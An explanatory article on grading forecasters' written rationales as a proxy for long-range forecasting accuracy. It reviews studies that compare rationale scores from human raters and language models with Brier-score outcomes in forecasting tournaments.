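# Grading forecast rationales as a proxy for long-range forecasting skill

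## What it means to grade a forecaster by written reasoning

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events by judgment rather than by a fixed statistical formula. A forecaster, who may be a person or a language model, reads a question, such as whether two countries will sign a treaty by a certain date, and answers with a probability, often adding a written explanation called the *rationale*. Organisers normally wait until the question resolves, meaning its outcome is known, and then compare the probability with what happened. After enough questions, they know which forecasters to trust.

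This routine doesn't work for questions about 2050, because a forecast made this week can't be scored for a quarter of a century, long after people have made decisions based on it. Scoring old forecasts doesn't solve the problem either. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises and found little to learn from them, because forecasters had often been too vague to check, had rarely put numbers on their confidence, and in most cases had left no baseline for comparison.

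### The proposal

Some therefore propose grading the rationale instead. A person or a language model reads it without knowing the outcome and scores it, usually against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with a scale for each. The grade is used as a proxy for the accuracy score, which isn't available yet.

Psychologists have a fair idea of how good probabilistic reasoners work. They ask how often events of this kind happen, look for evidence against the answer they favour, and resist well-known biases. If these habits show in a forecaster's written reasoning, a grader can assess them without waiting for the outcome. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compare the alternatives. Past accuracy requires a track record, which takes weeks or months to build even on short questions. Cognitive tests require a separate sitting,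 and habits of updating only show when a forecaster returns to the same question several times. A single rationale is enough to produce a grade. For distant questions, a rationale also has the advantage of concerning the forecast at issue, whereas a track record on next month's elections concerns a different sort of problem.

The idea of grading forecasters by their written reasoning has appeared in several places. A participant in psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggested it for a forecasting contest that needed results within the week. Contestants would write a full rationale for two or three of the questions, and three judges would spend ten minutes on each, using a clear rubric like those used in competitive speech leagues. The participant admitted that this was subjective but thought it worth trying, partly because it would show how well the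 judges' scores matched the final standings.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a more elaborate method, Reciprocal Scoring, which divides highly accurate forecasters into teams and asks each team to predict another's median judgment. That judgment may be a probability for 2050 or a rating of how insightful an explanation is, and the teams learn in "days, not decades" how close they came. Karger and his colleagues want such measures treated as imperfect proxies and trusted only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias or help predict actual outcomes.

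Developers of machine forecasters also grade written reasoning. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) train a language model on rubric grades because outcomes take weeks or months to arrive, and training on outcomes rewards lucky guesses along with good reasoning.

### One rationale under a rubric

Karvetski and colleagues reproduce a rationale from a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The question was whether the six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster gave this a 2% chance. In 33 words, close to the median length for that tournament, the forecaster explained that time was running out, that the United States kept insisting on discussing nuclear weapons, and that Kim had not signalled any willingness to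 do so.

Suppose that a grader applies four criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points.

- **Base rate.** The forecaster offers none. A sentence on how often suspended talks restart within any given fortnight would have supplied one. Score: 0.
- **Evidence.** There are three relevant facts (the deadline, the American position, Kim's silence) but no source for any of them. Score: 1.
- **Counter-argument.** The forecaster does not ask what could bring the parties together at short notice. Score: 0.
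- **Fit between text and number.** Every reason points towards "no", and 2% is a firm "no". Score: 2, though a stricter grader might give 1, since nothing in the text favours 2% over 6%.

That makes three points out of eight. The forecaster would have lost more points under a criterion for attention to the question's terms, because the question included a condition about wartime command of South Korean forces that the rationale doesn't mention.

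Yet 2% looks like a good forecast. The answer would be "yes" only if representatives of all six governments met within eleven days at an event officially described as a resumption of the talks. The forecaster may well have known how unlikely that was and not written it down. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that people leave out reasoning that is tacit or that they have no time to type, and that they also write justifications after the fact that played no part in producing the number. Someone grading only the text can't see the missing reasoning or tell which justifications were added afterward.

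### Persuasive, sound, accurate

A low grade on a good forecast is puzzling only if one expects the grade to measure accuracy. There are at least three things it might measure.

A grade might measure how *persuasive* the rationale is, meaning how far it moves a reader towards the forecaster's answer. Length, detail and confident prose can all make a rationale more persuasive, but as Karvetski and colleagues note, one that sounds detailed or persuasive isn't necessarily right.

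A grade might measure how *sound* the reasoning is, given the information available at the time. Sound reasoning uses relevant and reliable evidence, considers other outcomes, and reaches a number that follows from the reasons. Or the grade might measure how *accurate* the forecast will be. A decision-maker with a question about 2050 wants accuracy, but the grader cannot observe it.

A forecaster can reason carefully and still give 10% to something that then happens, or reason carelessly and guess right. Chai and colleagues ran advanced language-model agents on 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket and checked 150 of the resulting runs by hand for reasoning errors. The runs with errors picked the correct outcome about as often as the runs without. The researchers conclude that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning. The finding is also a problem for grading forecasters by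 their reasoning. If flawed runs are right as often as clean ones, a grader who detects every flaw has still learned nothing about which forecasts to believe. The evidence is limited, since thirty questions are few and a tally of right and wrong answers ignores how good the probabilities were. Still, it shows that graders need separate evidence that well-reasoned forecasts are likely to be accurate.

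*WorldReasoner* (2026), an evaluation of language-model agents, uses a more objective standard for reasoning, but one that requires hindsight. It scores outcome, evidence and reasoning separately, and judges the reasoning by how well the agent identified the events that later proved causally important. For a forecast about 2050, graders could not apply this standard until the outcome was known. They also have no stock of model answers to grade against. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) trains on outcomes alone partly because detailed and correct examples of forecasting reasoning are so hard to obtain.

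FutureSearch argues that forecasters' rationales often matter more than their numbers. The company has an interest in the answer, since it sells a forecasting system built around readable reasons and models. It says that tournaments make forecasters hurry through thirty to fifty questions, which wastes the facts and models in their heads, and that executives given only a probability tend to ask what they are supposed to do with it. A FutureSearch employee added that reasons help in combining forecasts, because several estimates of 70% justify a higher figure if they are independent but not if they share a source.

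Even if all of this is true, a good rationale may not be a sign of an accurate forecast. The company itself points to an automated system that produced decent forecasts from arguments of very uneven quality, which weakens the case for judging a forecast's accuracy by its rationale.

A grantmaker who funds forecasting work replied that rationales take a lot of work to write and that, where a track record exists, as with weather forecasts, the number is useful on its own. The grantmaker also suspected that officials demand rationales partly because they don't trust the forecasts, in which case machine-written explanations may not help. Sceptics who used to say that forecasters make up their numbers will instead say that the language model is hallucinating. This concern is about persuasion, and a machine-written rationale could fail to persuade even if the forecast were excellent.

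### Why one outcome says so little

To find out whether grades track accuracy, one needs a measure of accuracy. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

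Now take a calibrated forecaster, meaning one whose 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time. Nine times in ten the event does not happen and the forecast scores 0.01. Once in ten it does happen and the same forecast scores 0.81. The forecaster reasoned no worse on that occasion. In general, if the true chance of the event is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

where (*f* − *p*)² is the penalty for a wrong probability and *p*(1 − *p*) is chance, which no amount of skill removes. For the calibrated 10% forecast the penalty is zero and chance contributes 0.09.

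A rival who answers 1% to the same questions is overconfident by a factor of ten, but whenever the event fails to happen, the rival scores 0.0001 and the calibrated forecaster scores 0.01. The worse forecaster therefore gets the better score nine times in ten. The calibrated forecaster does better only on average, by 0.0081 per question, and it would take roughly 180 independent questions of this kind for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

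A study of rationales can measure accuracy at two levels. *Forecast-level accuracy* is how well one forecast did, usually compared with other forecasts on the same question. Karvetski and colleagues define the local crowd as the median of the preceding eleven forecasts, and subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the crowd's. If the crowd stood at 20% and the forecaster at 10%, the result is +0.03 when the event does not happen and −0.17 when it does. *Forecaster-level accuracy* is how well one person did on average over many questions. To measure it, they rescale each forecaster's score against everyone else's on the same question and average over a season. They correlate this average with grades only for people who wrote rationales on at least ten questions. Averaging cancels much of the luck, so the same connection between reasoning and accuracy will look weak at the forecast level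 and considerably stronger at the forecaster level.

One rationale is enough to get a grade, but the stronger, forecaster-level figures come from averaging a person's grades over many rationales, as well as averaging the scores. Although collecting ten rationales is still far quicker than waiting for 2050, the forecast-level figure is the relevant one for a single rationale.

### How to read a correlation

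Studies mostly report the connection between grade and accuracy as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The number is hard to picture. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, discuss a translation that Dunlap published in 1994. Pick two forecasters at random. The probability that the one with the higher grade is also the more accurate is

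1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

provided that grade and accuracy jointly follow a normal distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve. The reasoning is geometric. Take the difference between the two forecasters in grade and the difference in accuracy. These differences also have correlation *r*, and the grade picks the right person whenever they have the same sign. After rescaling to a round cloud of points, the cases in which the signs disagree fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(*r*). Together the wedges take up a share arccos(*r*)/π of the cloud, and what remains is the formula above.

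If grades don't correlate with forecasting skill (*r* = 0), the grader picks the better of two forecasters half the time. This rises to 56% at a correlation of 0.2, 67% at 0.5, and 75% at 0.7. Many social scientists would call 0.5 a large correlation, but the grader would still pick the wrong forecaster in one pair out of three. Wuensch's *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (2015) gives a more familiar example. In Karl Pearson's 1896 data, the heights of fathers and sons correlate at 0.4, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's.

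The percentages assume normally distributed scores, but a single forecast of 10% can only score 0.01 or 0.81, so for individual forecasts they are a rough guide at best. They suit averages over many questions better, but even then they describe a pair of forecasters drawn at random from the whole field. A grade with an *r* of 0.5 might identify weak forecasters but fail to rank strong ones. It would then order pairs correctly much more than 67% of the time when one forecaster is poor, but barely more than half the time when both are good.

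## Studies that compare rationales with outcomes

Forecasting tournaments have produced hundreds of thousands of rationales for questions that have since resolved. Researchers can score these rationales and compare the scores with the outcomes without waiting for new questions to resolve. Trained people can code a rationale for the quality of its reasoning, but the work is slow. This was an obstacle for years, and early studies relied on word lists and simple statistical classifiers instead.

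### Skill in word counts

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, used forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a public website where anyone can forecast world events. They collected 441 yes-or-no questions. After removing very short rationales, non-English text and posts that were mostly quotation, they had 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people. They ranked these people by Brier score, standardised within each question so that nobody gained by picking easy ones, and compared the 500 best with the 500 worst.

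The best forecasters wrote longer rationales than the worst, averaging about 69 words compared with 47. They used more numbers and nouns and quoted outside sources more often. Their tone was flatter and their prose harder to read. They also expressed uncertainty more often and referred more to the past, while the worst forecasters referred more to the present and future. A classifier that used only single words and word pairs identified a forecaster's group correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a version that used three-word phrases, "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" were associated with the best forecasters, and "will continue to" and "it will be" with the worst.

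Leaving out the middle of the field makes this task easier. When Zong and colleagues instead used the top and bottom 1,000 people, which included nearly everyone, the success rate fell to about 65%. If the scores were normally distributed, sorting people into better and worse halves with 65% success would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.45.

They also tried to identify good forecasters from a single rationale. They trained their models on some forecasters, then ranked others using only the first rationale each had posted. Of the 100 people ranked highest by BERT, a small language model of the time, 67 were in the better half of forecasters. Ranking by the Brier score of the same first forecast gave 62. The difference of five could easily be chance, but one rationale apparently predicted skill no worse than one outcome did, and it could be used without waiting for the question to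 resolve.

The researchers also studied 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings per share. This time they tried to identify which of an analyst's own forecasts were accurate. The text again helped, though less than before. BERT correctly classified 64% of the 5,000 most accurate and 5,000 least accurate forecasts. As before, accurate notes had more nouns, fewer verbs and more references to the past, but this time uncertain language was associated with worse forecasts.

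Zong and colleagues suggest that good forecasters hedge more than bad ones, but that each forecaster is right more often when sure. Among the 19 analysts, those who hedged more made smaller errors on average, but the correlation was only −0.24, which could easily be chance with so few people. The contrast might also come from the difference between forecasting world politics and forecasting company earnings. Either way, a feature of the text that identifies good forecasters may not show which individual forecasts are accurate.

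### Rationales in the crowd's forecast

Rationales might also improve the crowd's combined answer. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, took 96,664 forecasts on 441 questions from the same website and trained a neural network to answer each question yes or no on each day it was open. The network had no information about who made each forecast.

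The network was right on 78.8% of days when given only the crowd's recent probabilities. Adding the rationales raised this to 80.8%, and adding the wording of the question raised it to 81.3%. A simple vote weighted by the probabilities, which required no training, reached 78.0%. In the last quarter of the time a question was open, the simple vote was more accurate than the full network (88.2% against 84.7%). Kotamraju and Blanco attribute this to the crowd getting wiser as evidence accumulates.

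They also conclude that rationales help most where the crowd does worst. On the hardest quarter of the questions, defined by how often simple votes went wrong, the full network was right on 64% of days and the weighted vote on only 29%. Almost any method that makes different mistakes from simple votes will look good on questions selected this way. A version of the network without the rationales reached 59% on them, so the text accounts for perhaps five points of the improvement.

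They then read 400 rationales by hand, half from correct forecasts and half from wrong ones, all from days on which their best network had failed. The rationales for 62.5% of the wrong forecasts gave no logical argument, compared with 47.5% for the correct ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but a grader would still have marked down nearly half of the correct forecasts for lacking an argument.

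### Looking for particular habits of thought

Most of this early work searched the text for anything that correlated with accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues include *What makes foreign policy teams tick*, a 2019 article by Michael Horowitz and others that tried to explain why some groups forecast geopolitical events better than others. Karvetski and colleagues think these studies showed that rationales contain useful information, but mostly lacked a theory of what good reasoning should look like.

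*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, published in 2022 under a different title, starts from two theories about which properties of rationales predict accuracy. The first concerns the use of comparison classes, the groups of similar past cases from which a forecaster can take a base rate. Asked whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile within a few months, one forecaster wrote about Kim's craving for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of this type had been in 2017, which gives at least a rough idea of frequency. The second theory concerns the willingness to set conflicting considerations against each other, typically with words like "however". Psychologists call this dialectical complexity. They call piling up reasons for the same conclusion, typically with words like "moreover",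 elaborative complexity, and the researchers didn't expect it to help.

To detect comparison classes, they trained a classifier on 200 rationales, two from each of 100 questions, one with a comparison class and one without. The classifier relied on words such as "year", "last" and "average". They measured complexity with an existing automated tool. They applied both methods to rationales from several tournaments, with participants ranging from paid online workers to *superforecasters*, the small group of top performers whom tournament organisers had selected. The top forecasters used more comparison classes, showed more dialectical complexity and, as Zong and colleagues had also found, wrote more about the past.

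Such a classifier responds to words that usually accompany a base rate and can't tell a sensible comparison class from a silly one. Extending the approach to dozens of reasoning habits would also have required a new set of examples for each. Large language models removed the need for these examples because they can score a text against a plain description of what to look for.

### Sixty markers, one score

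Karvetski and colleagues (2026) wrote sixty such descriptions, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, drawing on forecasting practice, research on biases and the psychology of language. They stated in advance whether each marker should go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither, and later grouped the markers into six families.

| Family | Number of markers | Examples, with the predicted link to accuracy |
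|---|---|---|
| Bias and emotion | 11 | Extreme Confidence (negative), Simplification Bias (negative), Inside View (negative) |
| Analytical reasoning | 13 | Statistical Reasoning (positive), Scenario Reasoning (positive), Causal Reasoning (none) |
| Alignment and discipline | 10 | Forecast and Rationale Align (positive), Timing (positive), Adjusting Up (negative) |
| Evidential sourcing | 8 | Authority Based (positive), Source Credibility and Reliability (positive), Teaming Agree (positive) |
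| Integrative reasoning and framing | 13 | Fact Based (positive), Dialectical Reasoning (positive), Abstract Reasoning (negative) |
| Attitude and uncertainty | 5 | Actively Open Minded (positive), Guessing (negative), Inevitable or Impossible (none) |

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA from 2011 to 2015. The team's forecasters wrote or selected 424,764 rationales. Many were stock phrases from a menu, including "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept only each forecaster's first rationale on a question, and excluded texts under ten words and questions that weren't yes-or-no. This left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions.

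The researchers sent each rationale to OpenAI's GPT-4o in a single call. The prompt contained the question, its resolution criteria, the date, the forecaster's probability, the rationale and all sixty marker descriptions. GPT-4o scored every marker 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. Scoring all the rationales cost about $400.

The researchers dropped ten markers that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. These included the Fermi breakdown, in which a forecaster splits a problem into parts, estimates each and recombines them, and checking how reliable a source is. Both are standard advice, but hardly anyone in the tournament wrote them down, so the study couldn't test whether they help.

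The researchers used LASSO to combine each rationale's fifty marker scores into one composite score. LASSO is a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. They split the questions into five groups and scored the rationales in each group with weights fitted on the other four, so that no rationale was scored with weights fitted to its own question. For forecasters, they averaged each person's marker scores over a season and fitted a separate set of weights, splitting the forecasters and seasons into five groups.

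As an illustration, the 2% forecast on the North Korea talks from the previous section might score 2 on Timing, since the deadline is the leading reason, and 2 on Forecast and Rationale Align, since the reasons all support a low number. It might score 2 on Inside View and 0 on Statistical Reasoning, because the forecaster never mentions how such talks went in the past.

The regression measures each score in standard deviations from the average. Its intercept for a single forecast is −0.045, roughly the average result in the sample, so forecasters who wrote rationales did slightly worse than the local crowd. The marker Forecast and Rationale Align has a weight of 0.023. Nearly all rationales show it to some extent, so a score of 2 might be only half a standard deviation above average, which adds about 0.012.

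The grade then depends largely on Extreme Confidence, which has a weight of −0.019, and it is unclear whether 2% counts as near certainty. If GPT-4o scores this marker 0, and that is half a standard deviation below average, the rationale gains about 0.010 and ends at −0.024, better than average (holding all the other markers at their averages). If GPT-4o treats 2% as near certainty and scores the marker 2, which might be one and a half standard deviations above average, the rationale loses about 0.029 and ends at −0.062, worse than average.

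The missing base rate does not count against this forecaster here, because the model for single forecasts gives Inside View no weight. In the model for forecasters, its weight is −0.027, so habitually writing this way would count against a forecaster. The talks did not resume, and the forecast's Brier score was 0.0004. If the local crowd's forecast had been 5%, the forecaster would have beaten it by 0.002, a difference too small for any grader to predict.

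### How closely the score tracks accuracy

The researchers registered their main test in March 2025, before scoring the full sample. They predicted that the marker score would do better than a score built in the same way from 122 older measures, including the comparison-class classifier, the complexity scores and a large psychological dictionary.

The marker score, which uses a large language model and sixty carefully defined markers, predicted accuracy better than the older measures, which count words. The improvement is clearer for single forecasts, where the marker score correlated with accuracy at .19 and the older measures were close to useless at .06. For forecasters over a season, the correlations were .51 and .39. At those levels, the marker score would correctly identify the better of two forecasters about 67% of the time, compared with 63% for counting words.

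The length of a rationale explains little of this. Length had practically no correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts, and a correlation of .24 with the accuracy of forecasters.

To see where in the range marker scores predicted accuracy, Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. In the lowest group, the average forecast did worse than the local crowd by 0.13 on the Brier scale. A forecaster would be expected to do that much worse by answering about 36 percentage points away from a crowd that had the probability right. By the third group, the gap had shrunk to 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed after that, rising by 0.01 across the middle three groups and by 0.02 across the top three.

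Forecasters showed a similar but less extreme pattern. Average accuracy, in standard deviations from the field, rose by 0.24 within the bottom third of grades, by 0.12 within the middle third and by 0.08 within the top third. A low grade is therefore a fairly good reason to discount a forecaster, but using grades to choose between two forecasters with high grades is little better than choosing at random.

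Part of this lopsidedness must come from how the study measures single forecasts. When a crowd is close to the right probability, an individual can do much worse than the crowd but can't expect to do much better. Bad forecasts are therefore spread over a wide range while good ones are bunched together, so the bad ones would be easier to separate with any grade.

The choice of language model made little difference. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader, the correlation was .15 for single forecasts and .54 for forecasters. The two models' marker scores agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of .59. Shuffling the markers or changing the output format left most scores unchanged.

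When GPT-4o was asked about one marker at a time on a sample of 500 rationales, only 60% of its scores matched the originals. It reported a clear mismatch between forecast and reasons in 497 of the 500. The researchers think that scoring related markers together helps a model tell them apart. This result also means that the markers don't work as independent measurements, so anyone who shortens or rewrites the list would need to check the scores again.

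### What goes into a good score

For single forecasts, the features with the largest weights are a fit between the reasons and the number (positive), Extreme Confidence (negative), Inevitable or Impossible (positive) and Confirmation Bias (negative). For forecasters, the fit between reasons and number again has the largest weight, followed by Simplification Bias (negative), attention to timing (positive), a mismatch between reasons and number (negative) and Inside View (negative).

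Statistical Reasoning, which covers the use of base rates, has a weight of only 0.001 in both models. Base rates may still be useful, because LASSO tends to put most of the weight on one of several overlapping markers, and Inside View is nearly the reverse of Statistical Reasoning, since it is described as a penalty for ignoring past cases. An individual weight therefore means little by itself. A rubric-writer who copied these weights would give almost no points for using a base rate but would deduct points for leaving one out.

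The results for the markers Extreme Confidence and Inevitable or Impossible are harder to explain. The first applies when a forecaster presents the outcome as nearly certain, and the second when a forecaster presents it as inevitable or impossible. These descriptions overlap heavily, but one marker lowers the score and the other raises it. GPT-4o may have reserved the second for cases where a rule or a deadline really did exclude an outcome, or one marker may be correcting for errors in the other in the regression. It is impossible to tell without reading the rationales that received these scores.

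The researchers correctly predicted the direction of most correlations. Of the 36 markers that clearly correlated with forecasters' accuracy (*p* < .001), 34 did so in the expected direction, as did 21 of the 23 that clearly correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts. Counting only clear correlations somewhat overstates the theory's success, but even among all fifty markers, 80% had the predicted sign. In one exception, forecasters who complained that a situation was too complex to forecast tended to be slightly more accurate.

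Some earlier findings also reappear in the weights of the older measures. Numbers raise a forecaster's score, while words about the future and the pronoun "they" lower it, much as Zong and colleagues found on a different platform with different people. The evidence on hedging is mixed. Zong and colleagues found that better forecasters used more tentative language, but a marker for speculative words such as "could" and "might" lowers the score in both of the 2026 models.

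### Compared with a track record

A correlation of .51 is easier to judge next to the alternatives. In a second study, which was not preregistered, Karvetski and colleagues fitted the weights on one season of the tournament and applied them to the next. They included forecasters with at least five scored questions in the earlier season and at least five rationales in the later one. The table gives the average correlation with accuracy over three pairs of seasons.

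| Indicator | Accuracy of a single forecast | Accuracy of a forecaster over the season |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | .13 | .57 |
| Marker score | .16 | .55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | .09 | .52 |
| Score from older text measures | .05 | .43 |
| Word count | .03 | .30 |

Track records are by far the best way to identify good forecasters. The marker score is about as useful for this as how people revise their forecasts. For judging a single forecast, the marker score is narrowly the best indicator, presumably because it is the only strong one based on the forecast itself. A track record can't distinguish a good forecaster's careless forecasts from their careful ones.

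Some of the .55 may have nothing to do with the text. This study multiplied each forecaster's average accuracy by the share of the season's questions that he or she had answered, so that a few lucky answers couldn't put anyone at the top. The model that produced the marker score for forecasters also used the number of questions as an input. Since an above-average forecaster who answers many questions gets a high adjusted accuracy, the model could partly predict this from activity alone. The .70 for past accuracy includes the same adjustment and is probably higher because of it too.

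The comparison also didn't include a cognitive test, so it doesn't show whether an organiser would learn more from an hour of testing than from ten graded rationales.

The researchers then tried to use the scores to improve a crowd's forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the best twenty or ten by some indicator, and compared the mean or median of those with that of all thirty. Selecting people worked best, whether by past accuracy or by average marker score. Selecting individual forecasts by marker score helped little, even though that score was the best predictor in the first column of the table.

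This follows from the lopsided pattern above. Dropping the lowest-scoring forecasts removes many bad ones, but a median already ignores most extreme answers, and the score hardly separates better from worse among the forecasts that remain. Selecting people this way would also be harder in real time. The researchers averaged each forecaster's markers over the whole season, so the ranking for an early question relied partly on rationales the forecaster had yet to write. An organiser would have fewer rationales to work from.

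### Did the score measure reasoning?

The 2011–2015 data leave room for several other explanations, one of which is that GPT-4o had already learned the outcomes in training. Its training data extend to October 2023, so they cover the years in which every question in the tournament resolved. If the model had learned that the six-party talks never resumed, it might score a rationale for a 2% chance of resumption higher than one for 40%. Its scores would then correlate with accuracy because of what it had learned about the outcome, not because of the quality of the reasoning.

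The tournament assigned some people to teams, and the organisers selected and cultivated superforecasters. Agreeing with a teammate has one of the largest positive weights for forecasters. This may be a sign of good judgment, or it may only show that the writer belonged to a strong team.

Grades could also predict accuracy by picking out diligent forecasters, even if their initial reasoning was no better than anyone else's. The accuracy measure covers every day that a question was open, which rewards people who kept returning to update their forecasts. Someone who writes a careful first rationale probably also comes back to update.

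Finally, the prompt included the forecaster's probability. Some markers need it because they check whether the probability fits the reasons, but it may also have influenced other markers, such as Extreme Confidence. If the crowd's forecast of 20% is right, someone who answers 60% can expect to do worse than the crowd by 0.16, whatever reasons they give. A language model with enough information about world politics to flag 60% as odd could mark the rationale down and turn out to be right without using the reasoning at all.

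Karvetski and colleagues tried six variations of their prompt, but all of them included the probability, whereas the older measures used only the text. Some of the difference between .19 and .06 may therefore come from the extra input rather than from better reading. The problem is less serious for forecasters, because the older measures reached .39 without the probabilities, and several of the largest weights are on features of the text, such as timing and Inside View. The simplest check would be to hide the probability and score the same rationales again.

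It may not matter to a decision-maker who has both the number and the rationale which of them the grade reflects, but it matters a great deal if forecasters are to be judged by their reasoning, as the proposal suggests. A grade that depends on the number partly reflects the language model's own forecast.

### New questions and new people

The researchers' fourth study addresses most of these worries. They applied the weights from the 2011–2015 tournament, without refitting, to a teamwork experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute had run with different participants and questions. The questions resolved in summer 2025, long after GPT-4o's training data end, so the data couldn't have included the answers. Participants wrote the rationales before meeting their teams or revising anything, which rules out strong teammates and frequent updating as explanations.

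Participants in this experiment predicted quantities instead of giving probabilities, stating a median, a 25th percentile and a 75th percentile for each. The researchers reworded five of the marker descriptions to suit this format and measured accuracy by ranking the forecasts on each question.

The marker score correlated with accuracy at .16 across 42,809 single forecasts and at .46 across 2,221 forecasters, only slightly below the original .19 and .51 despite different questions, people and format. Since the results are so similar, memory of the outcomes can't have explained much of the original result. The score again separated forecasters mainly at the bottom. Within the lowest third, their average rank rose by a tenth of the full scale, while within the top third the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

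This is the best evidence so far that grades can indicate accuracy before the outcome is known, but all 42,809 rationales concern just 24 questions, which resolved within the same few months. If a habit such as assuming that recent trends would continue happened to work that summer, everyone who wrote that way would have looked skilled. Adding forecasters wouldn't fix this problem; the study would need more questions. The graders could also see the forecasts, since the reworded markers involve checking whether the reasons match the median and the width of the range.

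Several of the paper's authors work at the institute that ran the experiment. That doesn't cast doubt on the numbers, but a team that had no part in designing the markers would provide a stricter test, particularly if it hid the forecasts from the grader and spread its questions over several years. The next section covers another comparison, which uses the human ratings that participants gave the same rationales.

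### Beyond geopolitical tournaments

Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the markers work on other kinds of judgment. They suggest intelligence assessments, policy briefs and medical recommendations as candidates. Each of these would need a new set of known outcomes, because the sixty descriptions come from theory but their weights in the composite score come from thousands of resolved forecasts. Users without such data, including those with questions about 2050, would have to use the weights from geopolitical forecasts.

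In the earnings forecasts that Zong and colleagues studied, hedging was a sign of lower accuracy, whereas in geopolitical forecasts it was a sign of higher accuracy. Weights fitted to geopolitical forecasters would therefore have rewarded the analysts for hedging when it should have counted against them, and the grades alone would not have revealed the mistake.

The researchers have also announced a companion paper in which language models search rationales for recurring patterns, instead of relying on a list drawn up by psychologists. This might turn up habits that the theorists missed, or ones specific to a given field, but it would also allow more chance correlations. The sixty markers came with predictions made in advance, so a chance correlation in the wrong direction counts against the theory. A search that can propose any number of patterns and keep those that fit has no such check,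 so it matters even more whether its results hold up on new questions.

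## How well human graders' ratings track accuracy

Karvetski and colleagues tested their markers on data that include two large sets of human ratings, one from the last season of the 2011–2015 tournament and one from the 2025 teamwork experiment, known as Team Dynamics. The tournament ratings were nearly useless for judging a single forecast, while the Team Dynamics ratings tracked accuracy slightly better than the markers did.

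### Rating tips against a checklist

*Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) describes two forecasting platforms that the organisers ran side by side in the tournament's last season. Forecasters on one platform could flag an explanation as potentially useful to others. The organisers then showed it as a "tip" to forecasters on the other platform who had already forecast the same question. These readers rated the tip from 1 to 5 and could revise their own forecast. They did not know who had written the tip, and they did not see the writer's probability.

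The rating scale referred to CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist that the Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters. A tip that didn't use the checklist was "not at all useful", and one that integrated it well was "extremely useful". CHAMPS stands for comparison classes, hunting for the right information, adjusting forecasts as evidence changes, mathematical and statistical models, post-mortems on past errors, and selecting where to put effort. KNOW covers politics: key players and their incentives, norms and protocols, other perspectives, and wildcards (unlikely events that would change the outcome).

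Raters had to combine these ten items into a single number, and each rater decided how much weight to give each item. Some items, such as post-mortems, are habits that a forecaster practises over a season and would rarely mention in a first rationale. The 33-word rationale on the North Korea talks would have earned some credit for key players and little for the other items.

After filtering, Karvetski and colleagues had 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, each rated at least three times and about eleven times on average. A rationale's average rating correlated at .07 with the accuracy of its forecast, so the better-rated of two forecasts would be the more accurate about 52% of the time. Across the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, the correlation was .40, so the better-rated of two forecasters would be the more accurate about 63% of the time.

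On the same people and texts, the marker score, with weights fitted on the three earlier seasons, had correlations of .23 for single forecasts and .50 for forecasters. The difference for single forecasts is far too large to be chance. The difference for forecasters might be chance (*p* = .097), but it is clearer in the larger sample of all 409 forecasters with at least one rated rationale, where the correlations were .42 for the markers and .26 for the ratings.

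GPT-4o saw the probability and the human raters didn't, an advantage it also had over the older text measures. Some of the gap between .07 and .23 may therefore come from this extra information rather than from better reading.

The graders' ratings did identify some of the worst forecasts. Within the lowest third of ratings, accuracy relative to the local crowd improved by 0.05 on the Brier scale as ratings increased. Above that, accuracy didn't change, so a tip rated excellent was no more likely to come with a good forecast than one rated middling.

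### A better result in 2025

After writing their own rationales, participants in Team Dynamics rated other people's without a checklist, scoring them from 1 to 5 for how much the rationales helped them update their own forecasts.

| | Tournament tips | Team Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales rated | 5,190 | 42,809 |
| Questions | 87 | 24 |
| What raters judged | Usefulness, by CHAMPS KNOW | Helpfulness for their own forecast |
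| Single forecasts: human ratings | .07 | .19 |
| Single forecasts: marker score | .23 | .16 |
| Forecasters: human ratings | .40 | .33 |
| Forecasters: marker score | .50 | .46 |
| Ratings and length (square root of word count) | .62 | .53 |

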